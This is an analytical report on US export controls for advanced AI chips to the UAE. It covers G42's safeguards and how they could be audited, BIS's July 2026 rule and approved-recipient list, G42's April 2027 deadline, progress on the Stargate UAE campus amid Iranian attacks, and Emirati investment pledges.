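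No outside audit of the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture appears to be public. G42's separate Frontier AI Safety Framework promises internal audits and annual external reviews, Intelligent CIO Middle East reported, but the framework concerns the risks of AI models, not who uses the export-controlled chips. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for G42 Cloud Technology LLC* is part of a public register of general cloud security controls, which also doesn't check who uses the chips.

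A convincing audit would start by comparing the serial numbers of all the chips that suppliers shipped with those in the data centres, and confirming that each working chip reports to the monitoring system. Busy chips draw far more electricity than idle ones, so if a hall used a lot of power while the logs showed little work, the auditor would know that the logs were incomplete.

Checking customers would be harder. The auditor would need to pick them at random, trace their owners independently and find out whether they resold computing time. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1% of customers were fronts, a random check of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance would require checking about 300. Even then, the auditor would have to recognise the front from its records. A good additional test would be to submit applications from invented companies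 with concealed Chinese owners and see how many Core42 accepted.

The auditor should also report which chips it could not examine, such as any in the planned classified cloud, and whether the Americans receiving the data could verify it without G42's help. G42 has legitimate reasons to keep floor plans, customer names and security weaknesses private, but it could still publish how many chips and customers the auditor checked, how many checks failed and whether G42 fixed the problems.

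The US government could do part of this without waiting for G42. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, January 2026) urged the government to publish the security and reporting requirements it had set for the company, but the government does not appear to have done so.

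## Did access to chips become more predictable after the meeting?

The security and reporting requirements for G42's chips came with its export licences. On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for new purchases by G42, the Emirati government and eight American companies, so they no longer have to wait for permission. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts, and most other Emirati companies still need licences. The July change probably owed more to the war with Iran and Emirati lobbying than to the working group.

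### What BIS changed

The July 2026 rule moved the UAE out of the restrictive Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into Group A:5, whose members have the easiest access to licence exceptions. TNW reported that this took the UAE from a tier that includes China and Yemen to one with India, South Korea and European states. The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four international groups through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS also vets recipients in the UAE one by one, whereas it trusts most A:5 countries as a whole.

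The new country group mainly affects goods other than AI chips. Its biggest benefit is an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters ship some sensitive goods to approved recipients without individual licences if they meet conditions such as keeping records. These goods include certain military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power.

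Squire Patton Boggs found another change that BIS had not drawn attention to. Emirati government bodies appear to have become eligible for a separate exception covering cybersecurity products, including intrusion software and network surveillance tools. Critics of surveillance in the UAE may have more reason to object to this change than to the easing of chip exports.

Under BIS's existing enforcement policy, moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have removed the licence requirement on AI chips for almost every buyer in the country. To keep the requirement, BIS rewrote the regulation on the less powerful grade of chip to name the UAE. For the most powerful grade, it announced in the Federal Register notice that it would keep enforcing the existing worldwide requirement in the UAE.

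That worldwide requirement comes from the Biden-era AI diffusion rule. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not legally rescinded it by July 2026, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The UAE's licence requirement for the best chips thus depends on text left over from a policy the administration has rejected. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. If BIS deletes the old text, it will need to write a new requirement for the UAE or let the control lapse.

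### Who is on the approved list

A supplier can send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a licence only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives them) and all the end users there are on the approved list. BIS put three kinds of recipient on it:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies do not qualify, and neither do the agencies' contractors or grant recipients.
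- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The government agencies and American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization. G42 and Core42 can receive only the computing equipment.

The July rule was a big improvement for G42. The company had sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security, but had to wait until November 2025 for permission to buy 35,000. BIS set no limit on quantity in the new rule, and three analysts writing for Just Security concluded that companies such as G42 could now buy millions of chips. Nvidia's output and the electricity available in Abu Dhabi will keep the number well below that for some time. The unpublished agreement of May 2025 may also contain a cap that still applies.

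The condition that "all end users" be listed probably does not cover customers who rent computing power over the internet. In US export regulations, an end user is someone abroad who receives and uses the goods, and these customers never receive a chip.

Some general restrictions still apply to recipients on the list, including the licence requirement for companies with parents in China or Macau. Covington also points to a BIS policy from May 2025. Under it, a supplier may need a licence if it has reason to know that a buyer will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy might stop a supplier who knows about a military project, but it would not obviously affect a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant.

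The Just Security analysts argue that the rule made it easier for Chinese users to access chips remotely, because the limits on that access came from export licences that G42 and the others no longer need for new purchases. Chips that G42 bought earlier presumably keep their licence conditions, so one data hall in Abu Dhabi could hold identical chips with different limits on who may rent them.

### How other companies can apply

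A company in the UAE that is not on the approved list can apply to BIS to be added. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant the decision and, if the secretary approves, start the process of adding the company. BIS considers, among other things, the applicant's past record and its ability to comply with the rules.

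The list may be the most useful part of the rule for smaller Emirati companies, because a company on it would not need a new licence each time it bought chips. The Jerusalem Post reported that an ordinary licence can take months to obtain.

But Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) points out that BIS did not specify what information applicants should provide, and that it remains to be seen how the process will work. BIS also did not explain what happens if the secretary misses the deadline, or how soon a successful applicant will appear on the list. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review export licence applications, have no stated role in these decisions. Leaving them out may speed up the process, but it also removes officials who might object on security grounds.

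BIS made a separate promise about MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's investment company, writing that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. The promise is one sentence in the rule's explanatory preamble, and Morgan Lewis notes that MGX still needs a licence for each transaction unless another authorisation applies. Some press coverage got this wrong. Circuit's *U.S. expands UAE access to chips, satellites, military technology*, for example, counted MGX among the companies that no longer needed licences.

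Favourable review makes approval likely, but BIS can still add security conditions or refuse. BIS did not explain why it had singled out MGX. The choice attracted attention because MGX had earlier used the Trump family's stablecoin, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

### A worked example: one shipment, six buyers

Suppose an American supplier wants to send 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The buyer, which has no Chinese parent company, will receive the chips and be their only end user.

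| Buyer | Before 10 July 2026 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An Emirati ministry | Needs a licence | Needs no licence |
| A state-owned company that is not on the list | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence, but can apply to join the list |
| G42 | Needs a licence | Needs no licence until 6 April 2027 |
| A Microsoft subsidiary | Needs a licence | Needs no licence, with no expiry date |
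| MGX | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence, but BIS intends to review the application favourably |
| A private Emirati company that is not on the list | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence, but can apply to join the list |

If the ministry pays for the chips but a contractor receives and uses them, the supplier needs a licence unless the contractor is also on the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check every end user, not just the purchaser.

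The same test applies to transfers inside the UAE. G42 could sell some of its chips to the ministry without a licence, but it would need one to sell them to the private company.

The list does not name every company in G42's group. BIS extended the American companies' approvals to their subsidiaries, but on the Emirati side it named only G42, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, leaving out Khazna, G42's data centre builder. This probably makes no difference if Khazna only provides the building and power, but if Khazna were the final recipient of the chips, the supplier would seem to need a licence.

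### The April 2027 deadline

The approval for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to the Federal Register. That date is 270 days after the rule took effect.

BIS gave the expiry date as 6 April 2027 in both the preamble and the regulation, but some law firms have published the wrong date. Egan and colleagues give 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on 14 July. Morgan Lewis gives the expiry as 270 days after 6 April 2027, which would be 1 January 2028.

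It is less clear what G42 has to do by then. BIS wrote in the preamble that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply through the 30-day process to keep their status. The regulation itself contains only the expiry date and BIS's power to change it. G42 could therefore become American and still lose its approval if BIS did not also issue a notice. BIS presumably would issue one, but G42 has good reason to settle that before it restructures.

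BIS also did not define "U.S. companies". The term could mean companies that Americans own or control, or ones that have their headquarters or legal registration in the United States. A company can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, Sheikh Tahnoon could register a company in Delaware, transfer G42's business to it and keep control of the shares. Or American investors could buy 51% of G42 while its managers stayed in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati shareholders kept special voting rights. BIS described Amazon and the other seven American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", so it may have had a different test in mind for G42, or it may have used the terms loosely. The vagueness gives American officials a lot of room to bargain, but makes it difficult for G42 to know which sale would be enough.

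#### Talks about American ownership

By July, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, described the same report more cautiously in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), writing that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans.

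In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They were also considering a new company in the United States and had made no final decision, according to TNW's account of the report. G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, alongside the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, but a majority sale would put G42 under American control.

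There appears to have been no public news of a deal by early December 2026, four months before the deadline. That leaves little time to value a company of this size, find buyers acceptable to both governments and complete a sale. G42 could instead apply to stay on the list as an Emirati company. It would need to apply by 2 March to be sure of an answer by 6 April, assuming BIS kept to its own timetable. BIS could also extend the approval. An extension of some kind seems more likely than a sudden cut-off, because the administration that granted the approval will still be in office.

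If the approval lapses, G42 will need licences for new deliveries. BIS did not say the company would have to give up chips it had already received, so G42 has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April. This weakens the deadline as a safeguard, although G42 will still want later generations of chips.

The expiry could also affect American companies. OpenAI's approval has no end date, but G42 is developing the Stargate UAE cluster. If G42 is the final recipient of chips meant for OpenAI's use, the supplier will need a licence once G42's approval lapses.

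#### How permanent the American approvals are

TNW argues that no operator can finance a project of several gigawatts if it has to keep re-earning its access to chips, and that American ownership is the only arrangement that needs no renewal. The first point is persuasive, since the campus will need new chips every few years. The second is overstated, because although the approvals of Microsoft and the other American companies have no expiry date, BIS can amend the list at any time.

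A later administration could also remove the UAE from Group A:5 quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the requirements to seek public comment and delay the start. BIS brought in the July rule without doing either. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the country's new status is purely administrative, and the Just Security analysts think it could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

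A reversal would be politically difficult, however, because Microsoft, OpenAI and other large American companies would oppose a rule that stranded their investments in Abu Dhabi. Their interest in continued access probably protects the UAE better than anything in the regulations does.

### Did the working group bring about the rule?

BIS announced the rule 106 days after the March meeting, where officials agreed to discuss making licensing more predictable. Such talks might produce a measure like the 30-day process. The Commerce Department took part in the meeting, and BIS described the chip approvals as consistent with the May 2025 framework, which the working group exists to implement. It is therefore quite possible that the group helped prepare the rule.

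But BIS did not mention the working group in the rule, and the reasons it gave were mostly about defence and trade. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its investment in the United States and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. BIS pointed to the UAE's trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there as evidence that the country could protect sensitive technology. It did not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or G42's proposed monitoring system.

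These omissions are significant because US officials had made security compliance a condition of access in March. If G42's safeguards had persuaded BIS to drop the licences, the agency would have had good reason to say so, since that would have been its best answer to critics. BIS may have reviewed the safeguards privately, but it has published no findings from such a review.

The reported lobbying fits the rule better. Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had sought easier access to chips for years, and they approached the White House directly after Operation Epic Fury began, according to the Wall Street Journal report in The Jerusalem Post. Their model was India, which had become a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and then received better trade treatment from Washington.

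The UAE's new export status from BIS looks a lot like India's. The UAE joined the same country group and gained easier access to chips, drones, satellites and military equipment. A working group on AI would have had little reason to deal with most of those goods. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also connected the announcement with the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran.

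The two governments may also have made a bargain over investment. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS had already linked chip licences to Emirati investment plans in October 2025.

The Emiratis did not credit the working group either. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) attributed the decision to decades of cooperation across six presidencies. G42 credited "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations" and compliance work by the UAE and its companies. The ambassador and G42 both had an interest in presenting the change as a reward for a long record rather than for a few months of war. But if the March meeting had produced the breakthrough, they would probably have mentioned it.

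The group may have helped with details such as the application process. The war and the direct approach to the White House better explain why BIS acted in July and why the change went so far beyond chips.

### Reactions to the rule

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "corrupt" and wanted Lutnick to testify about it, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Both were referring to Sheikh Tahnoon's financial ties to the Trump family. The White House again denied any conflict of interest. The rule contained no new evidence about why officials had made the decision.

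Security analysts had other objections. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. His criticism is fair, because BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rule.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned of "massive national security risks", according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*. McGuire, who led White House policy on chip export controls under President Biden, expected the rule to slow data centre construction in the United States, worsen the chip shortage and give China a back door to American computing power.

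BIS had asserted in the rule that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but offered no analysis. McGuire has the stronger argument while chips remain scarce, and Il Foglio reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, had recently warned that there was no immediate solution to the shortage. McGuire's prediction that companies would build the world's largest data centres in the UAE instead of the United States is less certain, because a place on the approved list does not make a site in Abu Dhabi cheaper to insure or safer from Iranian missiles.

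The Just Security analysis found that the United States had received no new Emirati security commitments in return, and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The matching investments that BIS mentioned had already been promised. G42's possible sale to Americans would be a real concession, but it was not complete when BIS granted the approval.

They also expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to become the template for such countries, although Squire Patton Boggs found nothing in the rule to show that BIS intends this. Each further exception would reduce Washington's control over where the most powerful computing clusters are.

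Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of the Emirati company Core42, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries, so his response was predictable. Still, the approved list gives its members a reason to follow the rules, because a company that BIS caught passing chips to China could lose its place on the list and the access that much of its business depends on.

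#### Whether the ownership condition costs the UAE sovereignty

TNW objects to the ownership condition on the grounds of the UAE's independence, calling it a much deeper intervention in the country's industrial strategy than a limit on chips. G42 first gave up its Chinese equipment, then agreed to American monitoring, and may now have to give up majority ownership. The earlier concessions brought only temporary permission. TNW also asks whether Washington will come to expect the same from other countries' leading AI companies.

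In March, Emirati officials had reserved their country's right to make sovereign decisions. Selling control of G42, which the UAE built up as a national champion, would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of that statement. But it is not clear that Washington imposed the idea. The Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials themselves said G42 planned to become American. They may have offered the change to win approval, or they may have been presenting a US demand as their own choice. Under the rule, G42 could also stay Emirati and apply again, but approval would not be guaranteed.

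How much the UAE would lose depends on the terms. A minority stake with strong voting rights could leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge, while a full transfer of control would let American owners decide which customers G42 serves and which models it develops.

G42 could also lose some customers because of American ownership. It could expose the company to demands for data under the US Cloud Act, which already worried the Emiratis. If Core42 becomes an American company to keep its supply of chips, the Emirati government may have to decide whether it still wants Core42 to run its planned classified cloud.

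## Have the chips, the data centres and the investment arrived?

By early December 2026 some of the chips had reached the UAE, but nobody had publicly reported that the Abu Dhabi campus had started running. Emirati investors had helped complete at least one very large purchase of American data centres, though the investment they could document was far below what both governments advertise. The easing of export controls in July removed a legal obstacle for the biggest chip buyers, but they still needed buildings, electricity and confirmed orders with Nvidia, and they were building in a country under attack.

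### Chips

The usual benchmark for chip deliveries is Reuters' unconfirmed figure of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The figure has been repeated so often that it sounds more official than it is. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* calls it a "quota" under the May 2025 framework, although the published text contains no number. Even if Reuters' sources were right, the figure is a maximum, so the UAE could import far fewer chips without anyone breaking a commitment.

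The firmest number is from November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Humain, a Saudi AI company, got the same allowance, as Varma reported in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42's allowance was 35% of its supposed yearly share and 7% of the supposed total for the country. It did not include chips for American companies in the UAE such as Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" to get its own approvals.

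The UAE was starting from a low base. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the country had a "couple of thousand" chips, but did not say which chips he was counting (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). He compared the coming increase to accelerating from 5 to 250 kilometres an hour.

The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* reported that Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026. The announcement came 170 days after the November approval and six weeks after the working group met. G42 had obtained some Nvidia chips during the Biden administration, so he presumably meant the first delivery under that approval. He gave no quantity, so the batch could have been a few racks or most of G42's allowance. More deliveries were due "in the coming months",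 according to Ata in *UAE receives first batch of next-generation US AI chips under strategic partnership*.

The July 2026 rule has made the total harder to track, because the government now has less reason to announce how many chips it has approved for G42.

### How much of the campus 35,000 chips would fill

The first part of the campus is to have a capacity of 200 megawatts. The chips in G42's original allowance would use between a sixth and a third of that, depending on how much power each chip needs.

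IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* gives a rule of thumb that one gigawatt can run roughly a million top-end Nvidia chips, including cooling and power conversion. At that rate of about 1 kilowatt per chip, 35,000 chips would draw 35 megawatts, or 17.5% of the first 200 megawatts.

The real figure is probably higher, because the GB300 uses more power than Nvidia's earlier chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters estimate that the data centre would hold about 100,000 processors, but it is unclear whether this meant the first 200 megawatts or the full gigawatt. A gigawatt would allow 10 kilowatts per processor, which is implausibly high, while 200 megawatts would allow 2 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts, or 35% of the first phase.

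So the November approval would have left most of the first phase empty. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies could fill the rest with their own chips, and since July G42 has been free to buy more.

By the same arithmetic, the figure of 500,000 chips a year looks a long way off for now. At 2 kilowatts each, one year's supply would need a gigawatt, five times the capacity that the campus was due to open in 2026. The campus could not power that many chips even if Washington allowed the UAE to have them.

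### Is the campus running?

The original target was a modest 200 megawatts in 2026, and it has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* and the Emirati embassy both gave that figure in May 2025. In November 2025, Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* that the campus "remains on schedule". A couple of weeks later, Al Mubarak promised that the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By the time of that promise, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

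The campus did not open in the third quarter. Khazna, the G42 company building it, said around the start of September that it still planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* noted that G42 had given no specific date.

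The most detailed outside estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres using satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, put the site's current power at zero and projected 200 megawatts from 1 December. This projection does not confirm that the site has opened. Epoch's latest image, which was a year old, showed two partly finished buildings. Epoch estimated progress since then by comparing them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that was more than a year late.

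As of 5 December, there was no public evidence that Khazna had met the target set in May 2025. It could still do so if two or three hundred megawatts come online before the end of the month.

#### Where the 500-megawatt figure came from

During the summer of 2026, some Emirati accounts more than doubled the target. Sharjah24 (2026) reported in June that a first phase of 500 megawatts would be operating by the end of the year. The UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts in 2026 in one version of its page on the partnership and 200 in another. Middle East AI News used 250 and said officials had also quoted 300.

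The embassy seems to have gone back from 500 megawatts to 200. Its 200-megawatt version describes the military AI task force that the two countries announced on 28 July, while the matching passage in the 500-megawatt version covers events only up to the export control change of 10 July.

Nobody has explained the higher figure. It might refer to the whole campus rather than OpenAI's part of it, or to all the power supplied to the site rather than the power that reaches the computers. The site was never very likely to have that much working capacity in 2026. Epoch estimates that each building provides 100 megawatts and takes about a year and a half to build, and it saw no clear sign of a third one in November 2025. Khazna would have had to start three more buildings after that and finish them in about a year, during a war, to reach 500 megawatts.

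#### The rest of the project

Two hundred megawatts is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. In October 2025 G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt within three years. Epoch's median estimate for completion is January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion, including the chips. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. Epoch based its date on construction before the war, so the date is probably quite uncertain.

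Al Eqtisadiah reports that the campus has stopped using the name "Stargate" for its first phase. Dropping the name does not necessarily mean the campus will be smaller. OpenAI has scaled back other international Stargate sites, but says it is making good progress in the UAE. It was meant to be the main customer, so any change in its plans would affect how quickly the site fills up.

### What the war changed

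Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces soon after the war started in February 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles.

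Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name in April. Its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the location of Stargate UAE, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. There appears to be no report of a strike on the campus.

#### A redesign

The war has changed thinking about where to build. Six people familiar with the project, including a US official and a Western diplomat, described the revisions to Reuters in September. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as military data, in facilities inside the mountains of the north and north-east.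 The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment.

The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some extra protection. Most of the change would affect the other four gigawatts, which are mostly unbuilt and therefore cheaper to move.

Spreading the sites out means one missile can no longer disable the whole project, but each site needs its own power connection, cooling, guards and air defence. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which is easiest when the chips are close together. A scattered network would therefore suit customers who mostly run finished models better than those who train new ones. It would also give auditors more places to inspect, including some that hold Emirati military data inside mountains.

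Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. That reply is consistent with the reported changes if they affect only the phases after the first.

#### Did the war delay construction?

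The war may have caused a short delay. The target for the first 200 megawatts slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, and the companies had to protect workers at the height of the fighting. The added defences presumably took time too. But Khazna has not blamed the war, and delays of a few months are normal for big data centres even in peacetime.

Costs are likely to rise, but it is less clear by how much. One of Reuters' sources expected blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling, which would add to the cost of building. Insurers probably charge more to cover a site that a hostile army has put on a map, but neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any premiums or refusals of cover.

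Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand or confidence. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. American cloud companies have not left the Gulf. Amazon recently announced up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, which is 1% of the capacity of a 5-gigawatt campus.

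Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the big cloud companies to spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech property with no servers. The UAE can pay for the buildings and air defences itself, but it needs American companies to put their equipment and customers there.

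### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. The pledge is older than the partnership, and the White House already called it "previously committed" in May 2025. It also covers energy and manufacturing, so the UAE could meet it in full while building few American data centres. The separate promise of matching American data centres is more relevant to AI.

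Officials and business groups quote several large totals, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

| Sum | What it refers to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Emirati investment in the US over ten years | A pledge |
| $1 trillion | All Emirati investment in the US so far, according to the UAE's ambassador | Described as already invested, with no breakdown |
| Over $200 billion | Commercial deals announced during Trump's visit in May 2025 | Announced, and partly American sales to the UAE |
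| Over $100 billion | Investments and deals announced in the year after the visit | Announced |
| $40 billion | Purchase of Aligned Data Centers by a group including MGX | Completed, but shared with other investors |
| $5 billion | The same group's further funding for Aligned | Committed |

The $1 trillion figure is the most misleading of these. In his May 2026 speech Al Otaiba said, "A trillion dollars already invested. $1.4 trillion committed over the next decade." A listener could conclude that the UAE had delivered most of its pledge in a year. Ata reports that the two sums are separate, so the trillion must be what the Emiratis have built up over a much longer period.

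The best available count for the partnership's first year comes from the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, which used public announcements to reach a total of more than $100 billion, according to The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026). The council exists to promote trade between the two countries, so it had no reason to leave anything out. It also included large Emirati purchases from American industries, which are U.S. exports. Even if the whole total had been investment, and the companies had already spent it, it could still have been well below the $140 billion average.

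That does not show that the UAE is behind. Large projects take years to plan, and spending under a ten-year programme would normally start slowly. But without published yearly targets, it is hard for outsiders to assess Al Mubarak's claim in June 2026, reported by TradeArabia, that "we are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago".

American statistics offer a stricter test, though they would not settle the matter either. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for foreign direct investment count only holdings that give the investor at least 10% of the votes in an American business. They leave out purchases of American goods, as well as smaller shareholdings and ordinary bonds, which sovereign wealth funds buy in large amounts. An Emirati total that includes all of these could be accurate by its own definition and still be many times the official figure.

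#### From a pledge to a working data centre

The purchase of Aligned shows that a headline sum can be a poor guide to new construction. A consortium including BlackRock, the American asset manager, and MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's AI investment company, completed the deal in July 2026 at an enterprise value of $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*).

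Enterprise value includes a company's debt, so the buyers did not necessarily pay $40 billion in cash. The money they paid went to Aligned's previous owners, led by the Australian firm Macquarie, so the purchase itself added no data centres. The further $5 billion is more likely to pay for new ones. Only part of that money is Emirati, though, and the consortium had committed it but not spent it.

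Other projects are at earlier stages. Emirates Global Aluminium is still "advancing plans" for a smelter in Oklahoma, which Sharjah24 described as the first new one in the United States in nearly 50 years. MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI investment funds ever, according to Al Eqtisadiah, but a fund has to find companies to invest in, and they need not be American. Core42's plan to triple its American data centre capacity is closer to what the matching promise requires.

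Checking that promise requires knowing the power capacity of the American data centres that Emirati money has paid for, and neither government appears to have published it. No capacity is confirmed to be running at the Abu Dhabi campus either, so there is not yet much to match.

### Easier screening for Emirati investors

Two American measures could make CFIUS's security screening easier for Emirati investors.

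The first is the Treasury's Known Investor pilot. Normally CFIUS has to work out who owns an investor, who finances it and what ties it has to other governments during the limited time it has to review a particular deal. Under the pilot, a frequent investor can supply that information in advance, so officials can concentrate on the American company it wants to buy. Funds such as Mubadala, which invest often, could save the most time, though the pilot does not exempt them from review.

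President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 also tied faster treatment to investors keeping their distance from American adversaries, including China. That could be a problem for Sheikh Tahnoon's investment companies, since one of them, Lunate, took over G42's old Chinese holdings.

The second measure is a side effect of the July 2026 rule. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but an investor must file before buying certain stakes in an American company if exporting the company's critical technology to that investor would require a licence. Suppose an Emirati investor wants a controlling stake in an American maker of advanced sensors that need a licence for the UAE. The investor must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completing the deal, unless the sensors qualify for certain licence exceptions.

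One of those exceptions is the part of Strategic Trade Authorization open to countries in Group A:5, which the UAE has now joined. Some Emirati deals may therefore no longer need a filing, but the benefit is probably narrow because BIS limits that exception in the UAE to recipients it has approved.

A separate rule also applies to many of the largest Emirati investors. A fund at least 49% owned by a foreign government generally has to file with CFIUS when it acquires 25% or more of an American business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The July rule did not change that requirement. CFIUS can also examine deals that did not have to be reported, so an investor worried about having to unwind a purchase later may choose to file anyway.
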